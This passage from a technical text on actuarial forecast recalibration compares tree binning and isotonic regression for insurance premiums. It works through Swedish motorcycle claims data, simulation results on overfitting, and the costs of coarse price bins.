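Lindholm, Lindskog and Palmquist proposed a third method in 2023. They fit a regression tree with the original forecast as its only feature. The tree splits the range of forecasts where the split most reduces the squared error, then splits the resulting bins in the same way. The number of bins is chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits trees on part of the data and evaluates them on the rest. Each case's corrected forecast is the average outcome in its bin, so the corrected forecasts are auto-calibrated in the fitting sample.

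The analyst has to choose the minimum bin size and the number of parts for cross-validation. The division into parts is random, so the same settings can give different results. Wüthrich and Ziegel got 4 bins in one run and 8 in the next. They also object that the bins' averages need not rise with the original forecasts. But this isn't a fault if m does fall somewhere, because a tree, unlike isotonic regression, can reproduce the fall.

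Wüthrich and Ziegel's comparison used 683 claims from Swedish motorcycle insurance between 1994 and 1998, for damage from causes such as theft, fire and vandalism. A neural network predicted the size of each claim from the owner's age, gender and bonus class, the zone, and the motorcycle's size class and age. It produced 656 different forecasts, which isotonic regression reduced to 23. The highest value came from a single observation, so they merged it with the next-highest value, leaving 22.

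| Model | Gamma deviance | Root mean squared error | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.085 | 35,311 | 24,641 |
| GLM | 1.717 | 32,562 | 25,105 |
| GLM, isotonic (24 prices) | 1.641 | 31,578 | 24,641 |
| Neural network | 1.496 | 29,673 | 24,526 |
| Neural network, isotonic (22 prices) | 1.452 | 28,806 | 24,641 |
| Neural network, tree with 4 bins | 1.508 | 29,371 | 24,641 |
| Neural network, tree with 8 bins | 1.466 | 27,942 | 24,641 |

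All corrections restore the average claim of 24,641. The 22 prices are fairly easy to interpret. For example, the second-highest, 59,851, applies only to men, mostly around 25 years old and living in Sweden's three largest cities, with large and fairly new motorcycles.

The losses are weak evidence for isotonic recalibration because Wüthrich and Ziegel calculated them on the claims they used for fitting. Isotonic regression allows any non-decreasing correction, including leaving the forecasts unchanged, so it can't do worse than the original model on those claims. Merging the top two values reduces this advantage only slightly. Wüthrich and Ziegel considered 683 claims too few for a reasonable test on new data.

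### From the fitting sample to new cases

Auto-calibration in the fitting sample can be useless on other data. For example, the earlier premiums that equalled each customer's claims last year are auto-calibrated on those claims, and isotonic regression on the same claims would leave them unchanged.

A less extreme case is more typical of overfitting. Suppose 1,000 drivers all have a 10% risk of a claim, and 100 of them have one. A flexible model fits chance patterns in the features and forecasts 30% for a group of 100 drivers, 50 of whom had a claim. It forecasts about 7.8% for the other 900, who also had 50 claims. Isotonic recalibration on the same data changes the forecasts to 50% and 5.6%. These match each group's claim rate in the data, but they are worse than the original forecasts for new drivers, whose risk is 10% in both groups.

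Gatti found this pattern in the artificial Swiss motor portfolio after recalibrating six models by isotonic regression on their own learning data and applying the boosting test to new data. Two ways of dividing the portfolio gave 12 cases. The test rejected auto-calibration in all 12 before recalibration and in nine afterwards. In the 100 simulations with 60% of the policies in the learning set, the test rejected all six original models every time. The next table shows the results for the recalibrated models. A calibrated forecast would be expected to have about five rejections in 100 simulations and an average test statistic near zero.

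| Model | Rejections after recalibration | Average statistic before | Average statistic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 46 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| Additive model | 32 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Network, stopped early | 65 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Network, overfitted | 98 | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| Trees, stopped early | 96 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Trees, overfitted | 100 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

Recalibration helped five of the six models, and the GLM and the additive model came closest to passing. It made the overfitted trees worse because their ranking depends on the same claims that are then used to set the prices. Gatti attributes the failure to overfitted models ranking the cases too differently from the true means, but a wrong ranking alone would not cause it. The GLM in the simulation with the bend also ranks cases wrongly, and isotonic regression still makes it auto-calibrated.

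Estimating the correction on separate data removes this dependence, which is why Charpentier and colleagues recommend it. Wüthrich and Ziegel use the same data for both steps. They expect auto-calibration to hold approximately for new cases if the original model doesn't overfit, and they cite related work by Alexander Henzi and colleagues in which splitting the data made no relevant difference to accuracy. Gatti's results support reusing the data for simple models more than for flexible ones, because the trees that stopped early still failed 96 times out of 100.

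Estimating m on separate data does not make the correction exact either. Suppose an insurer estimates m from 100,000 policies, split into 20 price cohorts of 5,000, and each policy has about a 10% chance of a claim. Each cohort's observed claim frequency then has a standard error of √(0.1 · 0.9/5,000), or 0.42 percentage points. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies lowers the expected squared error only if the original forecasts are typically wrong by more than 0.42 points.

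### The lowest and highest forecasts

Estimates of m are least reliable at the ends of the range, where isotonic regression makes forecasts too extreme and local averaging makes them not extreme enough. Isotonic regression can even set the lowest premiums to zero. If the drivers with the lowest forecasts each have a 5% chance of a claim, 19 of them get a zero premium on average. If a new driver with a zero premium has a claim, the Poisson deviance is infinite. Wüthrich and Ziegel merge the outermost blocks by hand after looking at a plot, although they mention that one could use separate data to decide.

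A moving window pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, because the neighbours of the lowest premium all have higher premiums. This can introduce errors into premiums that were already calibrated. Suppose perfectly calibrated premiums are evenly spread between 100 and 200, and the window contains 20% of the policies. For every premium from 100 to 110, the window runs from 100 to 120, so the corrected premium is 110, although these policies cost only 105 on average. Premiums from 190 to 200 all become 190, although these policies cost 195 on average.

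### Accuracy lost through coarse prices

Recalibrating with the exact m never raises the expected loss. But a method that merges forecasts with different average outcomes can raise it, if discrimination worsens by more than calibration improves.

For the earlier premiums of 3, 6 and 8, the exact correction gives 2, 6 and 10 and lowers the mean squared error by 1.5. A method that puts the two higher premiums in one bin gives 2, 8 and 8 and raises the error by 0.5. When the tree used only four bins, correcting the Swedish network also raised its gamma deviance, from 1.496 to 1.508, even on the data used for fitting.

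In Denuit and colleagues' test on new French motor policies, described earlier, correcting the premiums mattered about twenty times as much as the choice of method. Of the corrections for auto-calibration, isotonic recalibration had the highest Poisson deviance and the smooth version of the correction in rounds had the lowest. The test did not include tree binning.

Wüthrich has become more cautious about using isotonic regression to set prices. In 2023, Wüthrich and Ziegel recommended isotonic recalibration for insurance pricing and welcomed the small number of distinct prices it produces. The 2026 guide still recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration, but warns that noisy data often make the resulting steps too crude for setting premiums.
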